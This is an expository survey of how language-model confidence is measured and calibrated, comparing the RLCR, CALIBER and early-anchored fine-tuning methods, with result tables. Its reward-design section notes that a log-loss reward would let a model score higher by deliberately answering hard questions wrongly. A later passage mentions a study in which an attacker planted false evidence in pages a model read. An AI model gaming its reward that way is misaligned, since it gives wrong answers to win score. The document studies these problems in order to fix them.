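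On the tweets, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 4 points while its ECE rose by 7, so its confidence probably went up. One possible reason is that TwitterPPDB counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link, whereas Quora pairs labeled as duplicates are supposed to have the same meaning.

The remedies worked much as they do for images. The temperature fitted on SWAG was 1.10, while the best one for HellaSWAG was 2.77, so temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG only from 11.9% to 11.2%. Label smoothing lowered the HellaSWAG ECE to 2.1%, but raised the ECE on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%.

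### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

Recent language models write out their answers, often after a long passage of reasoning, and researchers estimate their confidence in several ways. They can compute the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, or to the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. They can also train a separate estimator to predict from the text or the model's internal features whether an answer is right.

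A model generates a stated percentage as text, so it can write "90%" after an answer to which its softmax gave a probability of 60%. Ordinary training doesn't force the two numbers to match. Dividing the logits by a temperature changes how likely the model is to write "90%", but doesn't rescale the stated percentage, for example from 90% to 80%.

The computed probability reflects how well the answer fits the model's reasoning, even if that reasoning is wrong. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be Paris", the model will then write "Paris" with a probability close to 100%.

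In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared these readings on a single seven-billion-parameter model. The model was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The other six datasets cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. AUC here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Reading | ECE, HotpotQA (%) | ECE, six other datasets (%) | AUC, HotpotQA | AUC, six other datasets |
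|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 37 | 46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer | 36 | 42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe on internal features | 10 | 38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Separately trained classifier | 7 | 24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The answers are the same in every row, with 63.0% right on HotpotQA and 53.9% on the other datasets, so accuracy can't explain the differences between rows. The stated percentage and the computed probability had almost the same ECE on HotpotQA, but only the computed probability helped tell right answers from wrong ones. The trained estimators were well calibrated on HotpotQA and much less so on the other datasets. A claim that a model is calibrated therefore needs to specify how confidence was measured as well as the dataset.

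### Reinforcement learning and stated confidence

The model in that comparison had been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer, and a mistake scores no lower for being confident.

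Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the stated confidence $q$, with $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the reward averages $p^2$. At $p = 0.8$, stating 80% gives an average reward of 0.64, while stating 100% gives 0.60. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

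Log loss would not work here, although it too is a proper scoring rule. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, even if the model stated 30% confidence. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0, so the model could raise its score by giving wrong answers to hard questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
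|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| With the confidence penalty | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, ECE on HotpotQA fell by 16 points, but this apparent improvement in calibration came with a 23-point rise in accuracy. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 93% before training and 100% afterwards, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. If the miscalibration is all overconfidence, this sum equals the model's average confidence, so the trained model stated close to 100% for nearly every answer. Its AUC of 0.50 fits this, since constant confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so the rise in ECE came from higher confidence.

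The penalty cut the ECE on the new tasks from 46% to 21%, which is still a large average error. Part of the gain came from asking the model to analyze its own uncertainty in writing before stating a number. That instruction alone lowered the ordinary model's ECE to 39%. Training with the penalty but leaving out the analysis at test time gave 26%, so the penalty mattered more than the prompt.

A second experiment, with training on mathematics, shows that calibration can improve while accuracy gets worse. Training with the penalty gave an ECE of 25% on five other tasks, compared with 49% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the model was first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis, the ECE fell further, to 18%, but accuracy also dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

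### CALIBER: confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (*CALIBER*, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning also worsened calibration in two other models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. After training on mathematics, both had higher ECE than before on all three new tasks, even though accuracy was about the same or better.

Their own method makes the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the number should be the chance that the model will solve the question. Afterwards, it should be the chance that the answer it has just written is right. The model makes 32 attempts at each training question, and attempt $i$ earns

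$$R_i = c_i + f_i + \bigl[1-(p^{\text{pre}}_i-\bar c)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p^{\text{post}}_i-c_i)^2\bigr]$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right, $f_i$ is 1 if the response has the required format, and $\bar c$ is the share of the 32 attempts that were right. If 24 attempts are right, the target before reasoning is 75% for all 32 attempts. After reasoning, the target is 100% for the 24 right answers and 0% for the 8 wrong ones.

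Training on all the rewards at once failed at first, and the first numbers collapsed to a handful of values. The algorithm compares attempts at the same question, and the reward for the first number hardly varied between them, so the other rewards outweighed it. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the first number alone for 400 of the 500 steps with the smaller model, and for 100 steps with the larger one.

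They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, all trained on the same 30,000 mathematics problems. RLCR is Damani and colleagues' method. DCPO-lite trains the model to give one number after the answer, with a target halfway between $c_i$ and $\bar c$. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. For CALIBER, ECE is calculated from the second number. All figures are percentages.

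| Model and test | Accuracy, CALIBER | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO-lite | ECE, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2 | 60.9 | 14.9 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0 | 31.7 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0 | 78.9 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 29.6 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7 | 16.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
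| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0 | 41.8 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9 | 94.2 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 39.9 |

CALIBER's accuracy was within two points of ordinary reinforcement learning's on every test, and never higher when rounded to the nearest point, so its lower ECE reflects better confidence estimates. However, the tables give no standard deviations, and GPQA has only 198 questions, so small differences there are unreliable.

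Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. On mathematics, the smaller model was about as well calibrated after the swap (2.4%). On the new tasks, the swap raised ECE in all six comparisons, for example from 11.1% to 25.6% for the larger model on TriviaQA. The swap probably does the most harm to the second number, which the model states after reasoning. Before reasoning, both targets average to the model's success rate on the question, and the shared target is only less noisy. After reasoning, training a model to state 75% for every attempt at a question does not train it to state less for a wrong one.

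### SimpleQA and the limits of a learned number

On SimpleQA, where the models answered about 5% of questions correctly, every method failed badly. The larger model was better calibrated with DCPO-lite than with CALIBER, although CALIBER was better at separating right from wrong answers (AUC 0.67 against 0.60). The next table gives CALIBER's mean stated confidence, calculated from the paper's separate averages for right and wrong answers.

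| Test | Accuracy, 7B | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Accuracy, 30B | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 93% | 83% |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 59% | 71% | 57% | 89% | 68% |
| GPQA | 38% | 52% | 43% | 58% | 89% | 59% |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 37% | 34% | 5% | 88% | 45% |

Assigning 5% confidence to every SimpleQA answer would give a mean squared error of about 0.05. CALIBER's error was 0.16 with the smaller model and 0.21 with the larger one. Its confidence ranks the answers to some extent but is not reliable as a probability on SimpleQA.

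Finlay and colleagues suggest that the confidence stated before reasoning helps on new tasks because it reflects signs of difficulty in the question, such as its subject or format, but they have not tested this. The smaller model's results fit the idea, since its confidence before reasoning ranks the four tests in the same order as its accuracy. The larger model's results do not fit, because it stated about 90% confidence before reasoning on every test, and nearly all of the correction came afterwards.

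A more extreme case is CoCA-lite, which trains only the confidence that the model states before reasoning. With the larger model, its ECE on mathematics was 2.3%, almost as good as CALIBER's, but its AUC was 0.51, so its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy and ECE on all four tests fit a model that always states about 80%. That is close to its 83% accuracy on mathematics but 76 points too high on SimpleQA. A constant confidence would explain this overconfidence without any spurious cue.

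### Keeping fine-tuning close to an earlier model

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) work with computed probabilities instead. They noticed that models are often best calibrated early in fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4% during later training, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.8% to 6.3%.

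Their method, Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration, saves a copy of the early model and penalises the final one for moving away from it:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\, D\bigl[p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p\bigr] + \beta\, D\bigl[q^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p\bigr]$$

The divergence $D$ is the one used in consistency-guided temperature scaling, and $p$ is the current prediction. The second target, $q^{\text{early}}$, comes from the early model's internal features. The method averages these features over the training examples in each answer class, then assigns high probability to the classes whose averages are similar to the question's features.

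The first penalty acts like label smoothing with a different strength for each question. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0$, and each question has two options. If the early model gave the right option 95%, the loss is lowest at 99.2% confidence in that option. If it gave the right option 60%, the loss is lowest at 93.3%.

For language models, the "early" copy is either the pretrained model or one from the first 5 to 15 steps of fine-tuning. The method therefore mostly preserves calibration that pretraining already produced.

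Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-E, a set of easier school science questions, and tested it on ARC-C (harder school science), SciQ and CSQA (common sense). The table includes two versions of evidential deep learning (EDL), a method designed to represent uncertainty. One of them, IB-EDL, also suppresses excessive evidence for an answer. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, anchored | ECE, ordinary | ECE, EDL | ECE, IB-EDL | ECE, anchored |
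|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 92.8 | 92.7 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| ARC-C | 79.8 | 77.6 | 18.3 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| SciQ | 92.4 | 92.2 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| CSQA | 72.1 | 73.1 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 16.1 | 12.5 |

The anchored model had the lowest ECE on every dataset except SciQ, where EDL's was 0.2 points lower, a difference well within the variation between runs. On ARC-C the anchored model was better calibrated but lost 2.2 points of accuracy.

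If all the calibration errors are overconfidence, the ordinary model's mean confidence was between 97% and 99.5% on all four datasets, although its accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%. The anchored model's confidence fell from 94% on ARC-E to 86% on CSQA, while accuracy fell 20 points. This drop in confidence was an improvement over the ordinary model but still too small.

### Harder questions or misleading cues?

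The ARC results also help to distinguish a change of dataset from a harder task. ARC-C consists of questions that simple retrieval and word co-occurrence methods answered incorrectly. Word associations that a model learned to rely on from ARC-E would therefore mislead it on ARC-C, much as colour misleads a model when the digits' colours are reversed.

Nearly all of the ordinary model's overconfidence on ARC-C and SciQ would have been there without a change of dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-C itself gave an ECE of 17.2% on new ARC-C questions, compared with 18.3% after fine-tuning on ARC-E, and accuracy was 1.5 points higher. On SciQ, the ECE was 6.4% after fine-tuning on SciQ and 6.7% after fine-tuning on ARC-E. The model made more mistakes on hard questions but stayed almost certain of its answers.

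The change of dataset matters more once that general overconfidence is gone. The anchored model's ECE on ARC-C was 3.6% after training on ARC-C and 9.3% after training on ARC-E. Word associations could explain the difference, but so could the settings, which Xie and colleagues chose separately for each training set.

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) looked for a direct link between reliance on shortcuts and calibration. They fine-tuned five language models on eight text datasets. They counted a prediction as shortcut-driven if the words that contributed most to it were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label. They report that models with lower ECE tended to rely more on shortcuts.

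The evidence for that trend is mixed. When judging whether sentences are grammatical, BERT had the most shortcut-driven predictions (67%) and the lowest ECE (11%). When sorting questions by type, it again had the most (97%) but by far the highest ECE (39%). The definition of a shortcut is also broad, since it includes "awesome" in a positive review, where the word is good evidence. Bihani and Rayz measured calibration only on data like the training data, where a model can rely on a spurious cue and still be perfectly calibrated, as with the coloured digits.

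A proper test would plant a cue that predicts the label in the training texts, then reverse that relationship in the test texts without changing anything else. For instance, reviews with an exclamation mark could be mostly positive in training and mostly negative in testing. The reviews would be as hard to understand as before, so a wider gap between confidence and accuracy would have to come from the cue.

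Many of the tools for this already exist. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) provides a benchmark of shortcuts based on particular words, writing style and concepts, and reports that larger models are not reliably more robust to them. *UNMASK* (2026) measures how often a model predicts the label that a cue suggests when the true label is different. Both examine a model's answers rather than its confidence. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) measures confidence, and found 36.6% accuracy at a mean confidence of 76% when an attacker had planted false evidence in the pages a model read. However, the model had not learned in training to rely on that evidence as a cue.

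No published experiment seems to have reversed a learned cue in text and measured the change in calibration, so the spurious-cue explanation is still a conjecture for language models. Their overconfidence on new tasks is well documented, but most of it could arise because the new questions are harder and the models' confidence barely changes with difficulty.
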